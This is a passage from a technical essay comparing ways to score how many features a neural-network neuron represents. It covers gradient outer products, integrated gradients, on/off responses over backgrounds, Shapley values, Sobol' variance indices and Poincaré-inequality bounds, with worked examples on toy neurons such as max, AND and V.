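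The off-diagonal entries measure whether the derivatives tend to be large together and with the same sign, which can happen with or without an interaction. For example, the linear neuron (f1 + f2)/√2 has exactly the same matrix as the AND neuron, and the additive neuron (|f1 − 1/2| + f2)/√2 has the same matrix as the max neuron.

### The gradient matrix in toy and language models

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the average gradient outer product to entire networks to study how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth (more layers) and width (larger layers). For each trained network, it computes G for the function from inputs to outputs and takes its Frobenius norm F, the square root of the sum of squared entries. It averages the matrices before taking the norm, so F also reflects how much the gradients at different examples overlap.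 The order matters here as well. For the max neuron, F² is 1/2, but averaging the squared norms of the matrices at single points gives 1.

The toy model is an autoencoder that compresses 1,000 inputs into two dimensions. Each input is a feature that is active with probability 0.01. Because the network has one layer of ReLU gates, G depends only on the weights and on how often each gate is open, so it can be computed without storing a gradient for every example.

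Sun and colleagues trained it on datasets of 22 sizes, from 3 to 40,000 examples, with five random initialisations per size. F and the error on new examples rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, and both peaked at 500 examples. F was about 670 at the peak and about 2 at 40,000 examples.

A comparison by Sun and colleagues suggests that this drop in F does not come from the network learning cleaner features. With 40,000 examples, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the average training example has an F of 0 and a slightly lower error than the trained network (0.9924 against 0.9932). A small F is therefore compatible with having learnt nothing useful about individual features.

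The language models were 254 small Transformers in 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. Among the shapes with the lowest validation loss at each of the twelve sizes, F and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Among shapes of the same size, the correlation was at least 0.95 for sizes of 10 million parameters or more, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by error amplification. In linear regression, they prove that fitting noise can produce large coefficients, which raise both the prediction error and F. For the language models, they present this explanation as an interpretation that would need an intervention to confirm.

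None of this measures polysemanticity, because the derivatives in the language models are with respect to the input text, represented by 65,536 numbers, and not the true features, which nobody knows. Sun and colleagues call F a functional observable "rather than a count of semantic features".

The linear case shows why F doesn't count semantic features. A neuron with gradient (2, 1, 3) has an F of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, but so does a neuron with gradient (√14, 0, 0), which responds to only one feature. Doubling the weights of either neuron raises F to 56. Sun and colleagues also compute an effective rank, which is the square of the sum of G's diagonal entries, divided by F². They caution that it doesn't count semantic features either. It equals 1 for every nonconstant linear neuron, no matter how many features the neuron mixes.

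The evidence that such averages are practical to compute carries over to single neurons. Sun and colleagues estimate F by using automatic differentiation to multiply the matrix by random vectors, without ever forming all 65,536 by 65,536 entries. A neuron in Plettscher's experiments has at most 128 features, so one can compute its matrix directly.

### How many points are enough

Sparse features make random sampling less efficient. Suppose that each feature is present independently with a probability of 0.3 and is uniform between 0 and 1 when present. The AND neuron can be active only if both features are present, which happens at 9% of the points. At half of these, the features together exceed 1. The gradient is therefore non-zero at only 4.5% of all points, and the probability that 50 random points all miss this region is

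0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10.

In one out of ten such samples, every variant in the table would give the neuron a score of 0. With 100 points, the probability falls to 1%. A single point with nonzero derivatives is enough for a score of 2, since the two derivatives are always equal.

So neurons that need two features are fairly easy to detect, but those that need more are harder. A neuron that needs three features, ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2), is active at 0.45% of the points, so a sample of 50 contains no active point about 80% of the time. The corresponding neuron with five features is active at about 0.002% of the points. Even a sample of 3,200 points, the size of Plettscher's dataset with 32 features, would include an active one only about 6% of the time. This may matter less than it seems, because training is unlikely to produce a neuron that is active on so few examples.

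Small samples also bias the score downward. For the max neuron on the unit square, the true average gradient is (1/2, 1/2), but in most samples one of the two averaged derivatives is larger by chance. Dividing by the larger one lowers the score, which averages 1.64 with 10 points, 1.81 with 50 and 1.97 with 3,200.

F is biased in the opposite direction, because sampling noise adds to the squared norm. When Sun and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 96 to 192 for two of their language models, F fell by 21% and 14%. Scores averaged over different numbers of points are therefore hard to compare.

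Sampling more points doesn't correct the error caused by ties between absent features either. Suppose the max neuron is written as f1 + ReLU(f2 − f1), and the ReLU's derivative at 0 is taken to be 0. Then the gradient is (1, 0) at the 49% of points where both sparse features are absent. The average gradient is (0.745, 0.255), which gives a score of 1.34 instead of 2.

Sun and colleagues use the same convention and give their own extreme case. If the input of max(x, 0) is always exactly 0, the measured gradient is always 0, even though small random changes to the input would change the output. In a trained network with biases, a gate's input should rarely be exactly 0. Where it is, replacing absent features with tiny random values would move the input above 0 about as often as below it.

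### The trouble with the maximum

A good argument for the maximum is that a neuron meets Plettscher's criterion for representing a feature if and only if its largest absolute derivative exceeds the threshold. A mean can fall below the threshold even if the derivative is large wherever the neuron is active.

With sparse features, the score depends heavily on this choice. For f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1), the mean absolute derivatives are (1, 0.045, 0.045), which give a score of 1.09. The root mean square gives 1.42, and the maximum gives 3. A score of 1.09 would mean the neuron is almost monosemantic, while a score of 3 would mean it represents three features equally.

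The problem with the maximum is that it depends on the sample size, because adding points can raise the largest observed derivative but never lower it. The score can rise or fall as a result. In f1 + f2 + 10·ReLU(f3 − 0.95), the third feature has no effect up to 0.95 and a slope of 10 above it. The score is 2 until the sample includes a point with f3 above 0.95, and then it drops to 1.2, as if f3 dominated the neuron. Yet raising f3 from 0 to 1 increases the activation by only 0.5, half as much as either of the other features.

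The maximum cannot grow indefinitely, because a ReLU network with fixed weights has a finite number of gate patterns and so a finite number of different gradients. However, the limit may come from a region that a realistic sample never reaches. Using the same feature points for all neurons makes the comparison fairer, but it still favours neurons whose steep regions happen to be easy to sample.

Replacing the maximum with a high percentile would stabilize the score as the sample grows, but the score would then depend on an arbitrary choice of percentile instead of sample size. For example, the AND neuron with sparse features is active at only 4.5% of the points, so the 95th percentile of its derivatives is 0 and the 99th is 1. Its score is 0 with the 95th percentile and 2 with the 99th.

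The mean has the opposite weakness, and it can miss a function's variation entirely. Sun and colleagues describe a function that is 0 everywhere except for a narrow bump around each training example, so that it reproduces every example exactly. As the bumps get narrower, their slopes get steeper, but with more than two inputs the share of points they cover shrinks even faster, so the average gradient outer product approaches 0. A neuron that combined such bumps with an ordinary response to one feature would look monosemantic by any average.

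The mean absolute derivative still seems the better default for comparing neurons, because its errors shrink predictably with more points. The maximum is more useful as a check on the mean. If a feature has a small mean but a large maximum, the feature points that produce the maximum are worth inspecting.

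## Compare the neuron with each feature absent and present

A score from random feature points changes with the sample. Plettscher avoids this by using integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed to explain a network's output for a particular input. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. For a function F, the value it gives to the i-th input is

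IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi at x′ + α(x − x′) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral is the average partial derivative along this line. Multiplying it by the change in the i-th input gives a change in F.

The values of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, completeness, implies that if x and x′ differ in only one input and F differs between them, that input gets a non-zero value. Sundararajan and colleagues call this sensitivity, and plain gradients lack it. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), integrated gradients from 0 to 2 give the full increase of 1.

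Plettscher cites clarity, sensitivity and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function get the same values) as reasons for choosing integrated gradients. Averages of local gradients are also implementation invariant, so that property is little reason to prefer integrated gradients. But the method is clear, because the paths are fixed and anyone who repeats the measurement on the same network gets the same score.

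Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among the methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats symmetric inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such proofs, because each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The choice of path does not matter for a polysemanticity score.

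### Why the calculation needs no gradients

Each of Plettscher's paths starts at the baseline feature point 0, where no features are present, and ends at a point ei, where only feature i is present, at full strength. Plettscher approximates the integral in 50 steps, takes absolute values, and computes the sum-to-maximum score from them.

Only feature i changes along this path, and it changes by exactly 1. Its partial derivative is therefore the neuron's entire rate of change, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

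IGi = n(m(ei)) − n(m(0)).

Sundararajan and colleagues point out this special case. The right-hand side is the neuron's on/off response to feature i, which is the change in its activation when feature i goes from absent to fully present while all other features are absent.

We can therefore get the exact result by running the encoder and the observed model with and without the feature. For 32 features, this takes 33 runs, one with no features and one with each feature alone. These runs give the on/off responses of all neurons. Integrated gradients take 1,600 gradient evaluations per neuron and only approximate the same numbers.

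The approximation can be poor if a neuron's response starts close to the end of the path. For example, the exact on/off response of ReLU(f1 − 0.99) is 0.01. Taking the gradient at the end of each of fifty equal steps (f1 = 0.02, 0.04, …, 1) gives 1 at the last step and 0 at all the others, so the approximation is 1/50 = 0.02, twice the exact value. Taking the gradient at the start of each step would give an approximation of 0.

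This error can change a score. The neuron ReLU(f1 − 0.99) + 0.01f2 has two equal on/off responses and an exact score of 2, but the 50 steps give responses of 0.02 and 0.01 and a score of 1.5. Scores for most neurons should be more accurate, because the error is at most 1/50 of the sum of all the changes in slope along the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and recommend checking that the values add up to the difference in output. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the software that Plettscher uses, can return the remaining discrepancy. It also has another rule for placing the points, which would give about 0.0101 for ReLU(f1 − 0.99) with 50 steps. But when only one feature changes, the check requires n(m(ei)) and n(m(0)), whose difference is the exact answer.

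### The ratio that inspired the score

The monosemanticity ratio of Jermyn and colleagues uses the same feature points. If h(ej) is a neuron's activation when only feature j is present, the ratio is

r = maxj h(ej) / (δ + Σj max(0, h(ej))),

where δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by 0 for neurons that are never active. They call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

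The ratio uses activations, while the on/off response subtracts the baseline activation, n(m(0)). If n(m(0)) is 0 and no feature alone makes the activation negative, the activations and on/off responses are identical. The sum-to-maximum score of an active neuron is then 1/r, apart from the tiny effect of δ. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, so the only condition to check is that the neuron is inactive when all features are absent.

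Otherwise, the two measures can differ greatly. In a network with 512 features, the number Jermyn and colleagues use, the neuron ReLU(f1 + 1/2) has an activation of 1.5 when only f1 is present and 0.5 when only some other feature is present. The ratio counts this constant 0.5 as a response to each of the 511 other features, so 1/r is 257/1.5, or about 171. The on/off responses are 1 for f1 and 0 for the rest, which correctly gives a score of 1. In their experiments, the polysemantic neurons tended to have positive biases, so some of the measured polysemanticity may come from activation that no feature causes.

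Jermyn and colleagues changed the ratio for a task in which the network computes absolute values. For each example, they draw two feature points, compress the difference between them, and train the network to recover the absolute value of each feature's difference. These differences range from −1 to 1, and some neurons learn to respond to negative differences, so the changed ratio uses h(ej) + h(−ej) instead of h(ej). For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(−d1), where d1 is the difference in the first feature, outputs 0 when d1 = 1 and 1 when d1 = −1. Its original ratio is 0, as if it represented no feature, and its changed ratio is 1.

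### What a feature does on its own

Each feature alone raises the max neuron's activation from 0 to 1, so the neuron's score is 2. The V neuron's activation is 1/2 at baseline. Switching on f1 leaves it at 1/2, and switching on f2 raises it to 1, so the on/off responses are 0 and 1/2 and the score is 1. The activation drops to 0 halfway along the path for f1, but comparing only the two ends misses this drop.

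The AND neuron still scores 0, because neither feature can activate it alone.

Suppression can also go undetected. The neuron ReLU(f1 − f2) has on/off responses of 1 and 0, so its score is 1. But when f1 is fully present, switching on f2 lowers the activation from 1 to 0. Plettscher's definition counts suppression as representation, but a ReLU neuron that is already inactive at the baseline can't be suppressed further.

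A negative bias hides weak features in the same way. ReLU(2f1 + f2/2 − 1) has on/off responses of 1 to f1 and 0 to f2, although f2 adds 1/2 to the activation when f1 is fully present. This also matters for interpreting the ratio of Jermyn and colleagues, who found that their monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. They tested these neurons with one feature at a time, while their training examples contained eight features on average.

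### Average the response over the other features

The remedy is to measure the on/off response against many backgrounds, where a background is a set of values for all the other features. We draw a background, record the activation with feature i at 1 and at 0, subtract, and average the differences over many draws. For the AND neuron and a fixed value of f2, the response to f1 is

n(1, f2) − n(0, f2) = f2 − 0 = f2.

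If f2 is uniform between 0 and 1, the average response to f1 is 1/2. By symmetry, the average response to f2 is also 1/2, and the score becomes 2.

The table compares this remedy with the responses from the empty background, in which all other features are absent. All features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Neuron | Score from the empty background | Score of the average responses | Score of the average absolute responses |
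|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(f1 − f2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| \|f1 − f2\| | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging fixes the scores of the AND neuron and of ReLU(f1 − f2), but the responses of |f1 − f2| cancel, because switching on f1 raises the activation if f2 is below 1/2 and lowers it if f2 is above 1/2. Taking the absolute value of each response before averaging prevents this, but doesn't help with the V neuron, whose response to f1 is 0 in every background.

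Averaging the responses to a feature hides how they depend on the other features. As f2 goes from 0 to 1, the response to f1 falls from 1 to 0 in the max neuron and rises from 0 to 1 in the AND neuron. Subtracting the responses in two backgrounds gives the four-point test for interactions, so the individual responses are worth storing along with their mean.

For uniform, independent features, these averages equal the mean signed derivatives, but they differ for sparse features. If each feature is again present with probability 0.3, the AND neuron's gradient is non-zero at only 4.5% of random feature points. Its response to f1 is non-zero in 30% of backgrounds, because we always set f1 to 1 and only f2 has to be present by chance. For ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2), the figures are 0.45% and 4.5%. Detecting neurons that require combinations of features therefore takes far fewer samples with on/off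 responses than with gradients.

On/off responses also give rare events more weight than derivatives do. With the same sparse features, the neuron f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1) has average on/off responses of 1, 0.15 and 0.15 and a score of 1.3, compared with 1.09 from mean absolute derivatives. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The mean derivative weights a feature's effect by how often the data fall where the neuron is sensitive to that feature, while the on/off response measures the effect the feature would have at full strength, even if it rarely reaches full strength.

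The cost is modest. Fifty backgrounds and 32 features require at most 3,200 runs of the network, which cover all of its neurons.

### Shapley values and expected gradients

Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, places 26 explanation methods in one framework according to how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the feature's influence. In this framework, measuring an on/off response means removing a feature by setting it to 0 and examining the neuron's activation. The choice of backgrounds is part of the summary.

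Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, are another way to average over backgrounds. Let v(S) be the neuron's activation when the features in the set S are 1 and all others are 0, and let d be the number of features. The formula in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) then gives feature i the value

φi = ΣS [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

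where S runs over all sets of other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference in parentheses is an on/off response. Its weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random ordering. With two features, there are only two backgrounds, each with a weight of 1/2. The AND neuron's responses to f1 are 0 and 1, so its Shapley value is again 1/2 for each feature.

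These weights are poorly suited to sparse features. Each possible number of other present features gets the same total weight, so with 32 features, the single background in which all 31 others are present gets 1/32 of the weight. If each feature has a 0.3 chance of being present, this background practically never occurs. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), the calculation for d features depends on d2^(d−1) differences, which is about 69 billion for 32 features. Drawing backgrounds from the data reduces both problems.

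Shapley values also satisfy completeness, which can be a disadvantage for a polysemanticity score. For |f1 − f2|, the activation is 0 when both features are absent and when both are fully present. The two Shapley values must therefore sum to 0, and since the features are symmetric, each is 0.

Integrated gradients from the empty feature point to the point where every feature is 1 would at least let the features interact. For the AND neuron, this also gives 1/2 per feature. But f1 equals f2 everywhere on this path, and the max neuron has no gradient where they are equal. Depending on how the software handles ties, one feature could get 1 and the other 0, which would make the score 1 instead of 2.

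Expected gradients replace the single baseline with many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baseline x′ from the data and the position α uniformly between 0 and 1, and average

(xi − x′i) × ∂F/∂xi at x′ + α(x − x′).

They introduced the method because a single baseline makes some inputs look unimportant by construction. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so it always gets an attribution of 0. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also describes a version of Shapley values with random baselines.

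To turn expected gradients into averaged on/off responses, we draw a background from the data and hold every other feature at its background value while feature i moves from 0 to 1. Standard expected gradients instead move all features together and are used to explain the output for one particular x.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution identifies the features that matter for the model's predictions. Expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of them, but mostly by small margins. On one measure, for example, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03. These results support using finite changes instead of a single local gradient, but are weaker evidence for using many baselines.

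### Why a zero value doesn't prove insensitivity

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such values when the method is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

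Suppose that we know only the value a method gives to feature j at an example x, and want to know how the model responds when this feature changes by up to δ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take all values within δ of xj and some beyond them on either side, and the baseline falls outside this δ-range at least some of the time.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours we want to distinguish with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

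Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can reliably distinguish one local behaviour from another. Specificity is the probability that the test accepts the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the probability that it detects the second when that one is present, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that specificity can be at most 1 minus sensitivity, a bound that random guessing achieves without using the model.

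The proof constructs models with the desired behaviour near x and then adjusts them further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. Three neurons with a single feature illustrate the idea, with a baseline of 0 and an example at f1 = 0.8:

| Neuron | Behaviour near f1 = 0.8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 0.4 | Flat | 0 |
| \|f1 − 0.4\| | Rises with slope 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(f1 − 0.4) | Rises with slope 1 | 0.4 |

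The constant neuron and |f1 − 0.4| both have an attribution of 0, but only |f1 − 0.4| changes with f1 near the example. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't imply that the neuron is insensitive to the feature. |f1 − 0.4| and ReLU(f1 − 0.4) are identical for every f1 above 0.4, but they have different attributions because they differ at the baseline.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Plettscher's endpoints, because a feature at 1 is at the edge of its range. But comparing only the endpoints can still miss a neuron's sensitivity to a feature. The V neuron's on/off response to f1 is 0, even though its slope just below f1 = 1 is 1.

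The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature increases the output and if the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. They varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

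### A different question and a direct answer

On/off responses are still meaningful given these results. An on/off response measures only how much the activation changes when a feature goes from absent to fully present against a particular background. The theorem applies when the response is used to infer something else, such as the effect of a small change in the feature. It would be a serious objection to reading a score of 0 as "this neuron represents nothing", but not to reporting the response itself.

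If the absolute value of the neuron's response exceeds Plettscher's threshold θ, the neuron meets the formal criterion for representing the feature, provided that the path from feature absent to feature present consists of possible feature points. The path has length 1, so the average slope along it also exceeds θ in absolute value, and the derivative must do so somewhere on the path. A small response does not rule out that the neuron meets the criterion.

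Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. They consider a test of whether a feature has any effect on the output within a distance δ. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, and a real effect reaches at least ε somewhere, then n random evaluations detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten features that may have to change together, about 20,000 evaluations are necessary, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. At the same rate, 32 features would require more than ten trillion.

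A complete search is therefore infeasible even for Plettscher's small networks, but we can test many more than two values per feature. For example, we could set feature i to 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 in each background, record the difference between the highest and lowest activations, and average these differences over the backgrounds. The V neuron then gets 1/2 for each feature and a score of 2, and the max and AND neurons keep their scores of 2. With 50 backgrounds and 32 features, this takes 17,600 runs. It could still miss a narrow peak between two grid values, but if the slope never exceeds L, the peak can rise at most 0.05L above the higher of the two neighbouring activations.

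## Measure how much of the neuron's variation depends on each feature

On/off responses and ranges over a grid show how far a feature can move a neuron's activation, but not how much of the neuron's ordinary variation comes from that feature. We can measure that using the variance V, the average squared difference between the neuron's activation and its mean. If the features are independent, V splits exactly into parts due to single features and parts due to combinations of features.

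Variance has some advantages over slopes. It needs no derivatives, so it works even where the activation is flat or its slope is undefined. An activation that falls and then rises again still varies, so the two halves of the V neuron can't cancel. Shares of variance also don't depend on the scale we use for a feature. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* illustrates this with the sum of two normally distributed inputs. If we replace each input with its rank in the distribution, from 0 to 1, each input still accounts for half of the variance, but the mean squared derivatives become infinite.

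### Splitting the variance

The usual method comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in the survey *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, describe it for any function of independent inputs. With n short for n(m(f)), the neuron's activation is

n = n0 + Σ ni(fi) + Σ nij(fi, fj) + …,

where the terms have the following meaning:

- n0 is the mean activation.
- ni(fi) is the average activation at a given value of fi, minus n0. It is the feature's separate effect.
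- nij(fi, fj) is the average activation at given values of both features, minus n0 and the two separate effects. It is their interaction.
- Further terms cover combinations of three or more features in the same way.

Each term averages to 0 over any one of its own features. If the features are independent, the terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to V. Dividing each variance by V gives the Sobol' indices. The first-order index Si is the share of V due to the separate effect ni, and the interaction index Sij is the share due to nij. The total index Ti is the sum of the shares of all terms that contain fi. An interaction counts towards the total index of every feature in it, so the total indices can add up to more than 1.

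For the AND neuron with uniform features, the mean activation is 1/6 and the mean squared activation is 1/12, so V = 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18. At a given value of f1, the neuron is active only if f2 exceeds 1 − f1, and its average activation is f1²/2. The variance of f1²/2 is

(1/4) × (1/5 − 1/9) = 1/45.

The first-order index of f1 is therefore 18/45 = 0.4. By symmetry, the first-order index of f2 is also 0.4. The remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction between f1 and f2, so each feature has a total index of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

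We can also measure the total index Ti without computing the separate terms. We draw a background and two independent values of feature i, and record the difference between the two resulting activations. Ti is half the mean squared difference, divided by V. This is close to an averaged on/off response, except that the feature moves between two random values instead of from 0 to 1. If the feature is always 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p, the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so Ti is p(1 − p) times the mean squared on/off response, divided by V.

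With N draws and d features, this takes N(d + 1) runs of the network. For 32 features and 10,000 draws, that is 330,000 runs, which cover every neuron. Engineers often find the method too slow because a single run of a physical simulation can take hours, but it is practical for networks as small as Plettscher's.

We should take the square roots of the total indices before computing a polysemanticity score from them. The linear neuron with gradient (2, 1, 3) has total indices of 4/14, 1/14 and 9/14. Taking the roots preserves the gradient's proportions of 2 : 1 : 3 and the score of 2, which the indices themselves would change. The AND neuron also scores 2. The neuron f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1) has total indices of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.24, and its score is 2.26.

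Total indices are safer than first-order indices because a first-order index can be 0 even when the neuron depends on the feature. For example, the neuron (f1 − 1/2)(f2 − 1/2) depends on both features, but its average activation is 0 at every value of f1 and at every value of f2, so both first-order indices are 0. Its interaction index and both total indices are 1.

### Either feature or both

The table shows the indices of several two-feature neurons, again with uniform features. Each neuron's two features have equal indices, so it scores 2.

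| Neuron | First-order index of each feature | Interaction index | Total index of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AND | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| ReLU(f1 − f2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| V | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| \|f1 − f2\| | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Sobol' indices give the V neuron a score of 2 without a grid of test values. They also show that the V neuron is additive and that most of the variation of |f1 − f2| comes from the interaction between f1 and f2.

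But they can't distinguish the max neuron from the AND neuron. At a given value of f1, the max neuron's average activation is (1 + f1²)/2. Subtracting the mean of 2/3 leaves f1²/2 − 1/6, which is also the AND neuron's separate effect. The two neurons' interactions have the same variance too. The max neuron equals f2 + ReLU(f1 − f2). The first term depends only on f2, so it adds nothing to the interaction. The second is the AND neuron with f2 replaced by 1 − f2, which doesn't change any variance because f2 is uniform.

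On/off responses do distinguish the max neuron from the AND neuron, since either feature alone activates only the max neuron. They also show that f2 suppresses ReLU(f1 − f2). Shares of variance can't show this because they have no sign.

Sparse features break this tie. If each feature is present with probability 0.3 and uniform when present, the interaction accounts for 69% of the AND neuron's variance but only 8% of the max neuron's. Still, a large interaction doesn't prove that a neuron needs both features, because it could come from an AND of rare features or an OR of common ones. For features that are either 0 or 1, "f1 or f2" is false exactly when both features are absent, so it has the same indices as "f1 and f2" would have if the probabilities of presence and absence were swapped.

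### What a small mean squared derivative rules out

The mean squared derivatives νi, called derivative-based sensitivity measures, limit how large a total index can be. Suppose u is a function of a single feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, and its average is 0. If u has small slopes, it can't move far from 0. By the Poincaré inequality, the mean of u² is at most 1/π² times the mean of the squared slope. The function cos(πx) reaches this limit, so no smaller constant would work.

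To apply the inequality to a neuron, fix the other features and let u be the activation minus its average over fi. The slope of u is the neuron's partial derivative with respect to fi. Averaging over the other features and dividing by V then gives

Ti ≤ νi / (π²V).

For the AND neuron, νi is 1/2, so the bound is 0.5 × 18/π², or about 0.91, while the true total index is 0.6.

The inequality justifies ruling out features whose derivatives are small enough. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* suggests a threshold such as 5%. If the bound is below 0.05, the feature's total index must be too. But a feature with a large mean squared derivative can still account for only a small share of the variance. For example, a small, rapid zigzag has steep slopes but hardly changes the activation.

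In a test with 20 inputs, Lamboni and colleagues found that the bound never exceeded 0.014 for the ten negligible inputs, so it correctly ruled them all out. For the third input, however, the true total index was about 0.165 but the bound was 7.98, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. The researchers suspect the main cause was the input's exponential distribution, because it occasionally produces large values at which the derivative is very steep.

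In a second test, a model of river flooding, the maximum yearly flow accounted for about 35% of the variance in how far the water rose above the dyke. The mean squared derivative with respect to flow was only 0.0000013, because flow is measured in cubic metres per second and takes values up to 3,000. Flow ranked among the influential inputs only after this derivative measure was multiplied by the constant for the flow's distribution.

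For neurons, the shape of the response also matters. Kucherenko and Iooss use a common test function in which each input has a V-shaped effect, like f1 in the V neuron. For this function, the bound is 48/π² (about 4.9) times the true total index. It still ranks all eight inputs correctly because their effects have the same shape, so it overestimates each index by the same factor. A sum-to-maximum score from root mean square derivatives would also be correct when all the effects have the same shape. The V neuron doesn't meet this condition because it combines a V-shaped effect with a linear one. Its features have equal shares of the variance, but their mean squared derivatives are 1 and 1/4.

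### Tighter bounds and their limits

Weighting the squared derivatives by where they occur can tighten the bound. A slope in the middle of a feature's range separates two large groups of examples, while a slope near the edge separates only a few examples from the rest. For a uniform feature, multiplying each squared derivative by fi(1 − fi)/2 before averaging gives a valid bound, with this weight replacing the factor 1/π².

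| Neuron and feature | True total index | Unweighted bound | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 + f2, either feature | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Max or AND, either feature | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| \|f1 − f2\|, either feature | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.5 |
| V, feature f1 | 0.5 | 2.43 | 2 |
| V, feature f2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The weighted bound is exact if the activation is linear in the feature. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, generalise this to any steadily rising or falling curve g that averages to 0. For a uniform feature, their weight is

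w(x) = −(1/g′(x)) × ∫₀ˣ g(y) dy.

The resulting bound is exact if the other features only scale the curve g or add something to it. Since the curve isn't known in advance, the feature's separate effect is estimated from data and used as g. In a test function with interactions and only 150 sample points, the unweighted bound for the most important input was above 1, and only the weight estimated from data gave a useful bound.

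This doesn't help with the AND neuron. Its separate effect is g(x) = x²/2 − 1/6, so the weight is (1 − x²)/6, and the bound is 0.75 again. The method can't be exact here because f2 both scales the response to f1 and changes the value of f1 at which the response begins. The theory doesn't cover the V neuron, because the effect of f1 doesn't steadily rise or fall. Heredia and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their method to the cost of a dyke, which first falls and then rises with the dyke's height, and their bounds for the height were rough.

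To show that a feature has a substantial share, we need a lower bound. Kucherenko and Iooss describe one that uses derivatives and the activations at fi = 1. For the AND neuron, it gives about 0.24, so the total index is between 0.24 and 0.75. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) improves on such bounds and points out that the older ones can't exceed the first-order index, so they miss a feature that acts only through interactions unless we add test functions of several features.

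The mean squared mixed second derivative also gives an upper bound for interactions, but this bound fails for ReLU networks, just as the second-derivative test does. For the AND neuron, it would give 0, although the true interaction index is 0.2.

Sparse features weaken the main inequality. If a feature is absent with probability 0.7 and otherwise uniform, the smallest valid constant rises from about 0.10 to about 0.31. The larger value is 1/k², where k is the smallest positive solution of tan k = −7k/3. With such features, the bound for the AND neuron is 1.9, which is useless. For features that are always exactly 0 or 1, no constant works. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* explains why, using an input whose possible values have a gap. A function can be flat on both sides of the gap and change only inside it.

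The decomposition and these bounds assume independent features. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the weighted bounds to inputs that depend on each other within groups but not across them. For a small network with known, independent features, estimating the indices directly is simpler than tightening the bounds. The inequality is more useful for interpreting gradients that are already computed.

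### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists also distinguish neurons that add the effects of different variables from neurons in which those effects interact. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to both what an animal sees and what its current task requires. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with the term "mixed selectivity" for this. It cites Fusi and colleagues (2016), among others, for the point that the way individual neurons combine the variables matters.

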